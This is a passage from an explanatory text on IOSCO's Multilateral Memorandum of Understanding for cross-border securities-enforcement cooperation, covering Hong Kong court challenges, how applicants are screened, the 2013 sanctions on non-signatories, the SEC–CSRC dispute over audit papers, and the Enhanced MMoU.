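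AA and EA went to court in Hong Kong in February 2016. They argued that the SFC had handed over compelled material without ruling out its use in criminal proceedings, that it had not made sure the Japanese authorities would keep the material secret, and that its power to demand the trading data was unconstitutional. The judge, Zervos, found all three points reasonably arguable and let the case proceed, but he rejected them all in February 2019.

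The Japanese regulators had promised the SFC stricter limits on criminal use than the MMoU required. Paragraph 10(a) would have let them help prosecutors, but they said they would use the material only for administrative or regulatory purposes. Mayer Brown's *Hong Kong Court Rejects Constitutional Challenge Against Section 181* (2019) describes a further written undertaking not to use statements covered by EA's privilege in any criminal case against him, or pass them to anyone else without the SFC's consent. A signatory whose law is stricter than the MMoU can therefore get narrower terms for a particular request.

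AA replied that the Japanese penalty was criminal in substance, whatever Japan called it. Zervos looked at how Japanese law classified the offence, what kind of offence it was and how severe the sanction could be, and decided the proceedings were civil. Their purpose was to take away illicit profit, and AA's records showed gains well above the penalty.

The secrecy argument failed mainly because the SFC had taken care to protect the information. According to Mayer Brown, the Japanese regulators were bound by Japanese law, the MMoU, a statement of intent between the two countries' regulators, and the written undertaking. The SFC had also repeatedly reminded them of their duties. According to *Hong Kong Court Confirms the SFC's Broad Powers to Share Investigation Materials*, by Hughes, Johnson and colleagues, the judge called the SFC's conduct "exemplary". He found that neither the media inquiries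 nor the public announcement had breached Hong Kong's secrecy provisions, and noted that the applicants had already sued the Japanese government in Japan.

This supports the MMoU as part of a package of safeguards, but it does not show what the court would have done if the SFC had relied on the MMoU alone and the recipient's domestic secrecy law had been weak. Zervos was also judging the sender's conduct. If a sender has taken reasonable care, a company harmed by a leak abroad will probably have to seek a remedy there, under foreign law, because the MMoU gives private persons no rights.

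On the demand for trading data, Zervos held that a person may refuse to answer if the answer would incriminate them. But the privilege does not normally cover existing records, and AA had answered without claiming it. He thought the SFC should warn people about the privilege in future. He also held that the application had come too late. SFC (2019) reported that the applicants had to pay the SFC's costs.

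Hong Kong's courts had already upheld the SFC's help to a foreign regulator in December 2017. Bird & Bird reported that mainland China's securities regulator had asked for information from Tang Hanbo, a Chinese national living in Hong Kong, and that the court confirmed the SFC was entitled to assist and had properly obtained a warrant. The SFC searched Tang's home and sent the seized material to the mainland, where he was fined more than 250 million yuan, according to Clifford Chance. Including Amro, there were three challenges in two places, and the regulators eventually won all of them.

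### How would anyone know about a leak?

AA's complaint does not prove that anybody leaked MMoU material. By the time of the announcement, the Japanese regulators had AA's documents and had attended EA's interview, so they could have been the source. But SFC staff and the firm that made the first report also knew about the case. The interview recording cannot have been the source, because the SFC sent it three months after the announcement.

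A lack of proven leaks would be weak evidence that signatories keep their promises. The target of an investigation may never learn that one regulator asked another about it, so it may have no reason to suspect a leak. If a story appears in the press, the target can rarely trace it to a particular office. The two regulators might find out how the information leaked, but the leak would embarrass both, and paragraph 11(a) makes their consultations confidential.

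Misuse inside a government would be even harder to detect. If a regulator showed a bank record to its tax authority without the consent of the foreign regulator that supplied it, the tax authority could open an inquiry and find other evidence to support its allegations. The taxpayer would see only that other evidence, and the foreign regulator might never hear of the case.

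## How does IOSCO decide who may sign?

A regulator that sends a file abroad may never learn whether somebody there misused it, so it has good reason to check beforehand which rules bind the recipient. IOSCO makes this check once, on behalf of all signatories. Any government regulator that is an ordinary or associate member of IOSCO may apply to sign. The applicant answers nine questions about its powers and duties and attaches copies of the laws it relies on. Appendix B of the memorandum sets out the questions and the procedure.

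The reviewers check only whether those laws give the applicant the powers it claims. They do not look at how often it has helped foreign regulators, how many investigators it employs or how well it secures its computers.

### Nine questions about the law

For each question, the applicant has to identify the relevant provisions and explain them. In plain words, IOSCO wants to know:

1. how the applicant can obtain the records of trades, payments and ownership that paragraph 7(b) lists;
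2. how it can take statements from people, or compel them to give one;
3. how it may pass all this to a foreign regulator, along with whatever is already in its files;
4. whether it can do so for every kind of case that the MMoU covers, from insider dealing to the running of an exchange;
5. whether it can help when it has no interest of its own in the case;
6. who has to keep the records, and for how long;
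7. which secrecy or blocking laws might get in the way;
8. which laws limit what a foreign regulator may do with the material, for instance by ruling out criminal prosecutions;
9. how the law protects the confidentiality of foreign requests and of the material that foreign regulators send.

A proper answer takes a lot of work. For question 1, under IOSCO's guidance, the applicant must explain who keeps each record and how the applicant obtains it. It must also cover people outside its normal reach, such as a broker who needs a licence but never applied for one, and describe the penalties it can use against anyone who refuses. If its country has no market in derivatives (contracts such as the InVision options, whose value depends on another asset), it must explain whether it could still help a foreign regulator investigate them.

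Company ownership is harder. The applicant describes every kind of entity that people can set up in its country, including trusts and partnerships, and every way of holding a share in one. Some countries have allowed bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically holds the certificate. Unless a notary or bank has to record each transfer, a regulator may find no document that names the owner.

In questions 7 and 8, the applicant must list the obstacles in its own law. A bank secrecy statute does not automatically disqualify an applicant, which can explain the legal basis on which it would still obtain and share the records, such as an exception for requests from foreign regulators. In question 5, the applicant explains whether it can help even if nobody has broken, or could have broken, its own country's law.

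### The question about confidentiality

Question 9 covers the messages and evidence that regulators send each other. IOSCO looks for rules consistent with paragraphs 10 and 11 of the MMoU, and its guidance divides the answer into four parts.

The applicant first describes its secrecy rules for staff, which must also cover the chairman, the board members and anyone who acts on the regulator's behalf. That last group would presumably include an outside accountant who helps with an investigation.

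IOSCO next asks about the penalties for breaking those rules. These may be criminal penalties, administrative penalties, or penalties under employment law, such as dismissal for a leak. IOSCO sets no minimum penalty, and the applicant does not have to report whether anyone has ever been penalized.

The applicant must then explain which other authorities in its country might get access to information from a foreign regulator, in what circumstances, what they could use it for and what secrecy rules bind them. IOSCO expects some authorities to have access, since the MMoU itself lets a regulator pass evidence to prosecutors. But a tax office's general right to inspect the regulator's files would be hard to reconcile with the consent rule in paragraph 10(b).

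Finally, the applicant explains what legally enforceable demands it may face and what defences it has against them. An American applicant could cite section 24(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, but would also have to mention the exceptions in section 24(g).

As support, the applicant encloses its confidentiality legislation, the provisions that give other people or authorities access to confidential information, and its internal code of conduct, "if any". The code is the only enclosure that might describe how the office handles files in practice, and a regulator without one can still pass. IOSCO does not ask who holds the passwords, whether the regulator vets its staff or how it responded to any past leak.

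### An application from start to finish

Suppose the securities commission of Velmara, an invented country, wants to sign. It can demand records from brokers and company registries, and its secrecy rules are strict. But Velmara's banking act lets banks refuse to give client records to anyone except a criminal court.

The head of the commission signs the application and emails it to IOSCO's secretary general. The secretariat checks that every question is answered, that each answer cites a specific legal provision, that the legal texts are enclosed, and that the application names a contact. It then assigns the file to one of seven verification teams.

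The teams consist of officials from member regulators who have experience in enforcement and in sharing information across borders. IOSCO tries to balance each team by region, language and legal tradition, and to include regulators of both developed and emerging markets. If a team member has a conflict of interest with Velmara, the next available team reviews the application.

IOSCO warns applicants that none of its reviewers will be experts in their law, so the team questions the commission by telephone and email, possibly in several rounds. The team asks how the commission would trace the payments behind a suspicious trade. The commission replies that a criminal court could order the bank to disclose them. The team is not satisfied, because most of Velmara's market-abuse cases are administrative and would never reach a criminal court.

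Before making a recommendation, the team sends the commission a draft of its report. The commission can correct mistakes and dispute the conclusions. If the team leaves any of the commission's comments out of the report, it must still forward them to the screening group.

The screening group's members come from regulators that have already signed. It meets three times a year, so an application that just misses a meeting may wait about four months for the next. The group studies the report and decides what to recommend. Because it intends to recommend against Velmara, it must first tell the commission in writing which provision the law fails to satisfy. In this case it is paragraph 7(b)(ii), on bank records. The commission may ask for a hearing.

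Three people decide: the chairs of IOSCO's Board, its Growth and Emerging Markets Committee, and the monitoring group, to which all signatories belong. They consult the chair of the committee for Velmara's region. If the three also intend to refuse, they must give written notice and offer another hearing. Anyone with a possible conflict of interest stays out of the discussion, both at this stage and in the screening group.

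If the commission still disagrees, it can ask the Board for a review at the next meeting at least thirty days later. The Board may confirm the decision or replace it. By then the commission has had one draft to comment on, two chances of a hearing, and a review. That is generous for admission to a non-binding agreement. But the review is not independent, because the three chairs decide under the Board's authority and one of them chairs the Board.

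A successful applicant signs Appendix A, the list of signatories, and can start sending requests at once. IOSCO posts the applicant's answers on a members-only website, so another regulator can look up Velmara's secrecy rules, but a company whose records might go to Velmara cannot. Signatories are responsible for updating their answers when the law changes.

The whole procedure usually takes several months. The screening group's workload is modest now that most eligible regulators have signed. It reviewed eight MMoU applications in 2024, according to IOSCO's *Annual Report 2024* (2024).

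### Appendix B, and countries that changed their law

Velmara's commission now knows which power it still needs. It can write to IOSCO and commit to seeking that power, and IOSCO will then list it as an Appendix B member. A regulator that already knows its law falls short can ask for this status from the start. It may also keep its listing private.

IOSCO lets the country choose how to close the gap. Velmara's parliament could add an exception to the banking act or give the commission its own power over bank records in the securities law. The screening group will assess draft legislation if the applicant asks, which reduces the risk that the regulator fails again after parliament passes the bill. Once the new law is in force, the commission answers the relevant questions again, confirms that its other answers are still correct, and goes back through the same bodies.

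An Appendix B member cannot make requests under the MMoU. The status may still help it get assistance outside the MMoU, because many regulators consider whether a foreign regulator would help them in return, and a formal commitment is some evidence that the member wants to.

Switzerland failed the screening. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, then the country's regulator, said it could not become a full member because of gaps in the Swiss rules on helping foreign authorities. An amendment to article 38 of the country's securities act, in force from 1 February 2006, closed those gaps, and the commission expected to be able to sign. Foreign pressure on Swiss secrecy went back decades, so the screening was not the only reason for the amendment. But the failed application did show which rules the legislature needed to fix.

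IOSCO reported that Switzerland's present regulator took part in a 2022 ceremony for new signatories of the Enhanced MMoU, the more demanding version of 2017. Bär & Karrer's *Federal Council Adopts Dispatch on the Amendment to the Rules* describes a further revision of the Swiss assistance rules, which the government started because international standards had changed considerably since 2016.

IOSCO first listed the regulators of South Korea and Uruguay in Appendix B because it had found that both countries needed to change their legal systems. In 2010 it assessed them again, found that they had closed the gaps and accepted them as signatories, according to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight*. The Korean regulator FSC (2024) also gives 2010 as the year it joined.

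Vietnam and Andorra signed the MMoU together in September 2013. VietnamPlus reports that Vietnam joined Appendix B in 2011 and needed two years to qualify. Its regulator said that countries unable to sign were considered to have inconsistent and opaque legal frameworks, so it saw signing as a matter of reputation as well as access to evidence. Andorra's monetary agreement with the European Union required it to join the MMoU before it could formally adopt the euro, according to IOSCO's announcement, reproduced by DerivSource (2013). In the same announcement, Georgina Philippou, who co-chaired the screening group, said that both countries had worked hard to change their legislation.

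These cases show that the route can lead to a change in the law, though they are successes that IOSCO chose to publicise. The twelve regulators that IOSCO named in January 2010 as recent invitees to Appendix B are a somewhat fairer sample. They included Sweden's, so the gaps were not confined to poor countries or offshore centres. At least five had signed by September 2013: those of Vietnam, Malawi, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina.

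### From invitation to penalty

At first, IOSCO only encouraged its members to sign. In 2005 its Presidents Committee set a goal that by 1 January 2010, every member with primary responsibility for securities regulation in its country should have signed or formally committed to seeking the powers it needed to sign. Regulators that wanted to join IOSCO would have to sign.

IOSCO announced in January 2010 that it had achieved the goal. According to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Completes Global Framework To Fight Against Cross-Border Market Abuse* (2010), 64 of 115 eligible regulators had signed and 46 had committed themselves, a total of 110, or 96%. That percentage depends heavily on the promises, since only 56% had signed. The remaining five regulators had done neither.

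Appendix B members had made a commitment with no end date, so in a resolution later in 2010 IOSCO asked them all to apply for full status by 1 January 2013. It planned a public "watch list" of those that failed to apply. Members that had never applied at all were to go on a separate list immediately.

Regulators could not meet this deadline by themselves. They often struggled to win support from their governments or legislatures for the necessary changes, Mondo Visione reported in 2012. In May of that year, when 82 members had signed and 40 had not, IOSCO promised those 40 technical help and political support, but also warned that it might limit their influence over its decisions.

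On 28 February 2013 IOSCO published the names of the members that had not signed and the progress each had made. This left little of the privacy that Appendix B had offered. Finextra reported it under the headline *Iosco names and shames non-signatories to MMoU on the exchange of information*. That September, when 97 of 125 eligible members had signed, the Presidents Committee met in Luxembourg and adopted the penalties, which IOSCO phased in over a year (IOSCO, 2013).

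| From | What happened to members that had not signed |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2013 | They could no longer nominate candidates for leadership positions |
| 31 March 2014 | IOSCO would ask those already in such positions to step down |
| 30 June 2014 | IOSCO suspended them from its policy committees |
| 30 September 2014 | IOSCO suspended their voting rights |

Each restriction would end when the member signed. In a separate resolution, IOSCO (2013) wrote the condition for new members into its by-laws. Regulators that were already ordinary members on 18 September 2013 kept that status. A national regulator that cannot sign may still join as an associate.

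The measures punish a regulator for a law that only its parliament can change, but IOSCO said it wanted them to influence governments and parliaments too. A regulator about to lose its vote on world standards can cite that threat when it asks its finance minister to seek a change in the law, although a minister who cares little about IOSCO may not be persuaded.

Another clause of the resolution could hurt non-signatories more. In it, IOSCO suggested that members consider precautions when licensing or supervising firms and people linked to non-signatory countries. Some members already had such rules. According to DerivSource, India required foreign investors in its shares and mutual funds to meet criteria such as living in a country that had signed either the MMoU or a bilateral memorandum with the Indian regulator. Hong Kong expected an overseas company seeking a listing to come from a place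 with reasonable arrangements for regulatory cooperation. Under rules like these, companies and investors can lose access to foreign markets because of a gap in their own country's law, and they can lobby their government to close it.

The number of signatories grew by 33 between January 2010 and September 2013, before any of the penalties took effect. So deadlines, public lists and practical help may have been enough to get many regulators to sign, although from May 2012 they also knew that penalties might follow. The increase has other possible explanations. New members had to sign to join, and IOSCO's chairs linked the MMoU to the campaign against bank secrecy that the G20 group of large economies was then pursuing.

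After the penalties, the number of non-signatories fell from 28 to 25, of which 20 were on Appendix B, according to Mondo Visione. By the end of 2024, there were 130 signatories, and seven ordinary members had not signed, six of them on Appendix B. The penalties probably contributed to some of the late signatures, but it is not possible to tell from the totals how many.

### What is a check of written law worth?

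When IOSCO announced the 2010 figures, it said that expert assessments had found the signatories "fully compliant" with the MMoU's requirements on cooperation and enforcement. Reviewers cannot establish full compliance by reading statutes, which show that a regulator may demand bank records but not whether it ever does, or whether the one lawyer who handled foreign requests has left. IOSCO's guidance requires signatories to be both able and willing to help, but none of the nine questions measures willingness.

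Syria's case suggests how a review of statutes can go out of date. In June 2010 IOSCO announced that the regulators of Syria, Iceland, the Maldives and Saudi Arabia had passed its review, and that the Syrian regulator would become a signatory once IOSCO approved its membership. Within about a year Syria was sliding into civil war. The statutes IOSCO had reviewed could have stayed the same while the regulator lost its staff, its courts or its contact with the banks.

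Reviewers can misjudge even the law itself, because they depend on what the applicant sends. A team that does not know the legal system may miss an obstacle in an act that nobody mentioned. Courts can also change the scope of a power, but the applicant sends in "laws, rules and regulations", and IOSCO does not specifically ask for court decisions. For about six months between the two Amro judgments, the British regulator's power to help the SEC was much narrower than it had believed, although Parliament had not changed the Act.

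The method still has advantages. It costs little, because officials from other regulators can do most of the work from their desks. It is also fairly objective. Every applicant faces the same questions, the reviewers have to name the provision behind a refusal, and the applicant can respond by pointing to an article of its law. If reviewers judged an applicant's competence or good faith instead, a powerful member would find it easier to keep out a regulator it disliked. A new regulator would also have no record to judge, and most records of past cooperation are confidential.

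The method also helps reformers. IOSCO identified a defect in the Swiss rules on assistance rather than criticising the regulator's attitude to cooperation, so the legislature had something it could fix with a bill.

These advantages seem to outweigh the objection when the question is whether a regulator has the power to obtain and send information. A regulator with no legal access to bank records cannot supply them, however many investigators it has, so it makes sense to check the law first. If a signatory has the power but does not use it, the regulators that ask it for help will notice and can complain to the monitoring group.

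The method is much weaker on confidentiality, because a sender usually gets no such warning. A talkative official or a badly secured server can expose a file even in a country with a flawless secrecy law. The sender knows from IOSCO's screening that an official who leaks would face a penalty, but learns very little about how likely a leak is. If the file is sensitive enough, the sender has to add its own safeguards, as Hong Kong's regulator did when it obtained a written undertaking from Japan.

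## What happens when a signatory cannot or will not help?

If a signatory does not answer a request, or refuses it and consultation does not settle the matter, the regulator that asked can go to the monitoring group. According to IOSCO's guidance, any signatory may go to the group if it believes another's willingness or ability to meet the terms has changed.

The monitoring group can only make recommendations. The decision belongs to the same three chairs who rule on applications.

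### Showing that a signatory has changed

Suppose that Velmara, the invented country whose bank secrecy kept it out of the memorandum, amends its banking act and signs. Five years later, a new parliament restores the banks' right to refuse. The monitoring group can establish this by reading the new act, much as IOSCO's reviewers read the old one.

Suppose instead that the law stays the same, but a minister tells Velmara's commission to stop helping a neighbouring country. The commission acknowledges each request, asks for clarification, and sends half the records eight months late. This is much harder to prove, because any single delay may have an innocent explanation and paragraph 6(e) allows some refusals. The neighbour also cannot easily tell whether Velmara treats other regulators the same way, because their requests are confidential. The monitoring group gives signatories a place to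 compare their experiences.

The three chairs may act only if they find a "demonstrated change in the willingness or ability" of the signatory to meet the terms. A change is hard to show when a regulator has been unhelpful since it signed. IOSCO checked the regulator's law at the start but not its willingness to help, so there is no earlier record to compare with. IOSCO could reply that the regulator declared its willingness by signing and has not acted accordingly.

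If the monitoring group thinks a complaint is justified, it can recommend several measures. IOSCO lists five as examples:

- giving the signatory time to comply;
- a full review by its peers;
- a public notice that it does not comply;
- suspension from the MMoU;
- termination of its participation.

IOSCO does not require the chairs to try the milder measures first. They must notify the signatory, explain their finding in writing and give it a chance to be heard. An expelled signatory can ask IOSCO's Board for a review.

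A regulator can also choose to leave the MMoU with 30 days' notice. It should then keep helping with requests it has already received until the requesting authority closes the matter. The MMoU has no matching clause for a regulator that IOSCO expels, so the others could lose any help they were still waiting for if they vote it out.

This makes expulsion a hard threat to carry out, because it would also hurt other signatories. Velmara would lose its right to ask more than a hundred regulators for evidence, and its companies might find foreign markets harder to enter. But every regulator with a suspect in Velmara would lose a partner, even if that partner had been answering only half of its requests. The others would lose little by expelling a small market that few investigators need, but expelling a very large one would hurt many of them, including those that had no complaint.

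### The Compliance Handbook

The MMoU covers all this in only about a page. The monitoring group meets once a year, at IOSCO's annual meeting, and most investigations cannot wait that long.

IOSCO's Board approved a Compliance Handbook in May 2024, and it took effect that October. The Handbook created a Compliance Triage Group, which sorts cases and makes the initial decisions with help from IOSCO's secretariat. A steering committee of the monitoring group also reviews cases in which a signatory may have fallen short. The Handbook sets time limits for the process, but IOSCO's annual report for 2024 does not give them.

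IOSCO describes the Handbook as clarifying the existing framework. Amending the MMoU would have been harder, because the signatories must recommend any amendment unanimously, and a regulator that expected complaints could have blocked it. The group that screens applicants also issues opinions on what the MMoU means, which could help when two signatories disagree about whether it covers a certain kind of record.

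IOSCO's account of the compliance system in the same annual report mentions no suspension or expulsion and gives no figure for complaints. This is weak evidence that IOSCO has never suspended or expelled a signatory. IOSCO could not easily hide an expulsion, because it publishes the list of signatories, but it could give a regulator time to comply, or send in other regulators, without outsiders knowing.

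The test also limits what IOSCO can punish. Russia's central bank, which regulates the country's securities markets, was a signatory when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The MMoU has no clause on war or sanctions, and an invasion does not in itself show that a regulator has become less willing or able to answer requests. A signatory that no longer wanted to send evidence to the Russian central bank could refuse each request on grounds of public or essential national interest, without involving IOSCO. Since requests and refusals are confidential, outsiders could not tell from the list of signatories how much cooperation with Russia had stopped.

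### Telling the client first

Some laws delay a request without blocking it. Swiss law used to require the country's regulator to inform a bank's client before sending the client's data abroad, and the client could then appeal to a court. A suspect would therefore learn of the investigation early and could delay the evidence by appealing.

The MMoU does not clearly forbid a rule that clients must be told before their data is sent, because it lets a regulator reveal a request when that is necessary to carry it out. Switzerland relaxed its rule in January 2016, when article 42a of the Financial Market Supervision Act took effect. The amendment allowed the regulator, in exceptional cases, to send the data first and inform the client afterwards if a warning would have defeated the purpose of the request.

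### The audit papers of Chinese companies

The SEC's dispute with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) was much harder to settle. The CSRC signed the MMoU in 2007, and three years later the SEC began asking it for the papers of Chinese audit firms. Cameron Elliot, an SEC administrative law judge, described much of the dispute in *In the Matter of BDO China Dahua CPA Co., Ltd* in January 2014.

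An auditor checks a company's accounts and keeps work papers, which record what it examined, what it was told and who confirmed it. They can show that a company lied to its auditor, or that the auditor noticed a problem and let it pass. The SEC was investigating ten companies that operated mainly in China and had securities registered in the United States. One of them sold seafood and had paid $27 million for a business whose main asset was the know-how for an algae-based drink. Five months earlier, that know-how had been sold for $8,600. The SEC wanted to see how the seafood company's auditor, Dahua, had tested the value.

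Some of the companies handed over their own records without much trouble, but the Chinese audit firms were the obstacle. One company, a maker of printing equipment, produced about 200,000 pages. As far as the SEC's accountant knew, neither it nor its Californian auditor withheld anything because of Chinese law.

On 7 June 2010 the SEC used the MMoU to ask the CSRC for Deloitte's papers on a solar-panel maker. At first the process worked as intended. The CSRC demanded the papers from Deloitte's Chinese firm on 6 July, and Deloitte delivered nineteen boxes on 23 July. But the CSRC did not send them to the SEC, and gave what Elliot called a "variety" of explanations.

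In March 2011 the SEC asked Deloitte directly for the papers. Section 106 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on company accounts, as amended in 2010, required the firm to comply. Deloitte told the CSRC, which answered that the firm must not give the papers to the SEC and that the SEC should request them through the CSRC. The SEC had already done so nine months earlier, without success. On 30 June 2011 it asked the CSRC for Deloitte's papers on the printing-equipment company, and again did not get them.

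After that, many of the SEC's investigators stopped asking. The team on the seafood case consulted colleagues, heard that earlier requests had been fruitless, and decided in about October 2011 not to send one. Teams investigating two clients of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) also decided against asking. In June 2013 a KPMG partner learned that the SEC had never asked the CSRC for her firm's papers, which concerned three more companies. The SEC therefore made no request to the CSRC about at least six of the ten companies.

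That complicates the picture of an American regulator that asked repeatedly and a Chinese one that always refused. Elliot also sealed much of his account of the regulators' dealings because he feared that his candour might disturb their talks. His public findings on Deloitte describe the two failed requests and one success. A Deloitte partner testified that, by the hearing in July 2013, the CSRC had sent the SEC the papers on another client, Longtop Financial Technologies, over which the SEC was suing Deloitte separately.

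### Secrets, and who decides what they are

A 2009 Chinese directive barred audit papers from leaving the country without official approval. The firms also cited the laws on state secrets and archives. On 10 October 2011 the CSRC and the finance ministry called them to a joint meeting and warned that anyone who sent papers abroad without permission would face legal penalties.

The firms could not find out for themselves which pages were safe to send. KPMG wrote to the state secrets and archives bureaus, and both replied that KPMG could not deal with them directly. The Deloitte partner understood a state secret to be anything whose disclosure would "affect the interest of the state", a definition that could cover a great deal.

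In practice, secrecy covered little of the material. In February 2012 the CSRC asked Deloitte to go through the solar company's papers and black out any secrets. A team spent about two weeks reading them page by page. Its list filled three to six pages, with five to ten entries on each, for a total of between 15 and 60. The entries included technical know-how and unpublished government policy. Bank statements, customers' confirmations and the company's books, which fraud investigators care about most, generally contained no secrets. Deloitte had an interest in appearing cooperative, but the CSRC reviewed the list and agreed with most of it.

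The CSRC then offered the papers to the SEC on two conditions, which Elliot's public account does not specify. On 8 May 2012 the SEC replied that the conditions were "inconsistent with the assistance" it needed. The next day it opened proceedings against Deloitte.

### Did the MMoU cover the papers?

The MMoU certainly covered the investigations, since they concerned suspected fraud and false accounts. It is less clear whether it covered the audit papers, which are not among the records listed in paragraph 7(b)(ii), though the SEC was entitled to ask for more than the list. But the representation about secrecy laws in paragraph 6(b) covers the information "set forth in 7(b)". China could argue that this meant only the listed records, and that it had never claimed its law would let audit papers leave the country.

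The screening would probably not have exposed the difficulty, because reviewers ask about the listed records and about papers in the regulator's own files, and a private firm's audit papers are neither. But American officials had evidence of the problem well before 2007. When the Chinese firms of Deloitte and PwC registered with the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2004, they enclosed a law firm's opinion that Chinese law prevented them from complying with the PCAOB's demands for documents. The PCAOB registered them anyway and told them to obey American law.

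China's argument is much weaker for the nineteen boxes. Once Deloitte had delivered them, they were in the CSRC's own files, and under paragraph 9(a) a signatory must provide what it already holds. The CSRC could still refuse on the ground that sending them would break Chinese law or harm an essential national interest. The MMoU allows both grounds and provides no judge to decide whether a signatory has invoked them honestly. But a few dozen secret entries hardly explain why the CSRC kept all nineteen boxes instead of blacking out those entries and sending the rest.

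The monitoring group would still have had trouble showing that the CSRC had become unwilling, because the CSRC never flatly refused to cooperate. It collected the papers, offered them with conditions, and kept telling the firms that foreign regulators should go through it. If IOSCO had expelled the CSRC, the SEC and the other signatories could no longer have used the MMoU to get Chinese broker and bank records as well.

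Other parts of the dispute lay outside the MMoU. It does not bind audit firms. China's finance ministry, which also regulates them, was not a signatory. The MMoU also does not provide for the PCAOB's routine inspections, in which staff check a firm's work without suspecting a particular fraud. IOSCO's Enhanced MMoU of 2017 specifically mentions audit papers, according to the SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*, but it came too late for these cases.

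### Punishing the auditors

In December 2012, after talks between the two regulators failed, the SEC brought a second case, against Deloitte, Dahua and the Chinese firms of Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC. The firms said they had no choice. A KPMG witness admitted that his firm "couldn't live with" a ban from the American market, but said he still had to comply with Chinese law.

Paul Atkins, a former SEC commissioner who later became its chairman, testified for the firms. He thought the SEC should keep working through agreements with its Chinese counterparts and, if necessary, ask the Treasury secretary or the president to intervene. Barring the firms, he argued, would leave Chinese companies with small, inexperienced auditors or none, and the harm would fall on American investors. The objection has merit, because the firms could not make the CSRC release anything. But the SEC had already spent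 two years on requests before it acted against Deloitte, and its cases were stalling. It put one investigation of a KPMG client on hold and left another inactive. It could still sue one of PwC's former clients for market manipulation, but it lacked the evidence to bring accounting charges.

On 22 January 2014 Elliot found that all five firms had wilfully broken the law. He barred four of them from practising before the SEC for six months and censured Dahua, which had already left the American market.

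By then the Chinese position had started to change. In May 2013 the CSRC and the finance ministry signed a memorandum with the PCAOB that allowed the board to obtain audit papers for enforcement cases and share them with the SEC, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Impact of Chinese State Secrecy Laws on Foreign-Listed Companies*. The memorandum did not cover routine inspections. That June the CSRC gave the firms a procedure in which the firm removes the secrets, a Chinese lawyer certifies that the firm followed the rules, and the client certifies that the work is proper.

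Less than a week after Elliot's decision, the SEC and Deloitte asked a court to dismiss the lawsuit over Longtop's papers. Berman Tabacco's *SEC v. Chinese Auditors Update* reports that the SEC had discussed the matter with the CSRC. The firms appealed against Elliot's ban, and the SEC agreed to review the case afresh and consider evidence that the firms had given the papers to the Chinese regulators, according to Mondaq's *SEC to Hear Appeal of Decision Barring Chinese Auditors*. In February 2015 the four firms settled for $500,000 each, and the ban never took effect.

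The timing suggests that pressure on the firms helped. The CSRC contacted Deloitte about Longtop in July 2012, two months after the first case began, and said it wanted to "resolve the deadlock with the SEC". But the two regulators' chairmen were also negotiating that month, and the CSRC had offered the solar company's papers before the SEC sued anyone over a company other than Longtop. The lawsuits may have sped up an arrangement that China was already prepared to make.

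### From auditors to share listings

The dispute over routine inspections went on for years. In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government's position prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years running. Congress shortened this to two years in December 2022. Under the Act, Chinese secrecy would hurt the Chinese companies that wanted American investors, and the Chinese government, which wanted them to raise money abroad.

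On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry on inspections and investigations. The agreement allowed PCAOB inspectors to choose which firms and audits to examine and to see complete audit papers, without deletions like those Deloitte had made ten years earlier. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained full access for the first time.

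China made this concession under a threat that IOSCO could not have issued. Expulsion from the MMoU would have ended the CSRC's right to ask for evidence, whereas a trading ban would have shut Chinese companies out of the world's largest stock market. The threat remains after the agreement, because the PCAOB can withdraw its finding if China obstructs the inspectors again, which would start the two-year count toward a ban.

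## What did the memorandum leave out, and what was added?

The MMoU's list of records does not mention audit papers, which gave China an argument for withholding them from the SEC. IOSCO began work on a longer list in 2010, when it asked the group that screens applicants to develop a standard that went beyond the MMoU. The heads of its member regulators endorsed the new text in May 2016, according to IOSCO's *Resolution on the Implementation of the Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2017), and the secretariat began accepting applications in April 2017. Like the original, the Enhanced MMoU (EMMoU) is non-binding and serves enforcement, and a regulator may sign only after IOSCO has checked its written law.

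### Five more powers

IOSCO calls the main additions the "ACFIT" powers, short for audit, compel, freeze, internet and telephone. IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions* explains the scope of each power, and some are narrower than their names suggest.

| Power | What a signatory must be able to do | What it need not do |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Obtain and share an auditor's work papers and communications | Obtain them itself, if a court or prosecutor can |
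| Compel | Make a person attend an interview, with a sanction for staying away | Make the person answer |
| Freeze | Freeze assets for a foreign regulator, or explain how to get them frozen and share what it knows about them | Freeze anything |
| Internet | Obtain a subscriber's name, address, payment details, network addresses and session times | Obtain the content of messages |
| Telephone | Obtain a subscriber's details and the numbers, dates and lengths of calls | Listen in, or make companies keep records for longer |

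Signatories with the full set of powers can also share recordings of calls and messages, including their content, kept by the firms they regulate. The EMMoU also fills some smaller gaps in the older list. It covers attempted offences and unexecuted orders, the latter because some manipulators place large orders only to cancel them. Signatories should also be able to trace money that someone has converted into other assets.

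IOSCO wanted to balance "the aspirational and the achievable", so it divided the signatories into two lists. Regulators on Appendix A.1 have all the powers. Those on Appendix A.2 have the first three but have not qualified for internet records, telephone records and recordings. They can apply to move to Appendix A.1 once their law allows it.

Two regulators use the EMMoU for all their requests to each other if both have signed it, and the MMoU if either has not. The SEC and the FCA have both signed, so in real life the SEC would have sent its request about Brannock Medical under the EMMoU. Because the United Kingdom is on Appendix A.2, the SEC could count on the FCA to make Tarnhow's owner attend an interview, but not to find out from a British telephone company who rang the accountant in Leeds before each purchase. The SEC could still ask for this, since signatories may do more than the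 list requires.

IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) also tightens some procedures. The requested authority must acknowledge a request and name a contact within seven working days, and must report progress within seven working days whenever the requesting authority asks. The evidence itself has no fixed deadline and is due "in a timely manner". But a regulator that ignores its partners will miss the short deadlines first, and its partners can easily prove that it did. The requested authority also needs written consent before it reveals that a request exists, whereas the MMoU requires only consultation.

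The EMMoU also makes clear that a regulator that receives unsolicited information may use it to investigate and enforce its own laws. Ontario has signed, so it could act on the FCA's tip about Tarnhow's Toronto shares without first asking how it may use the information.

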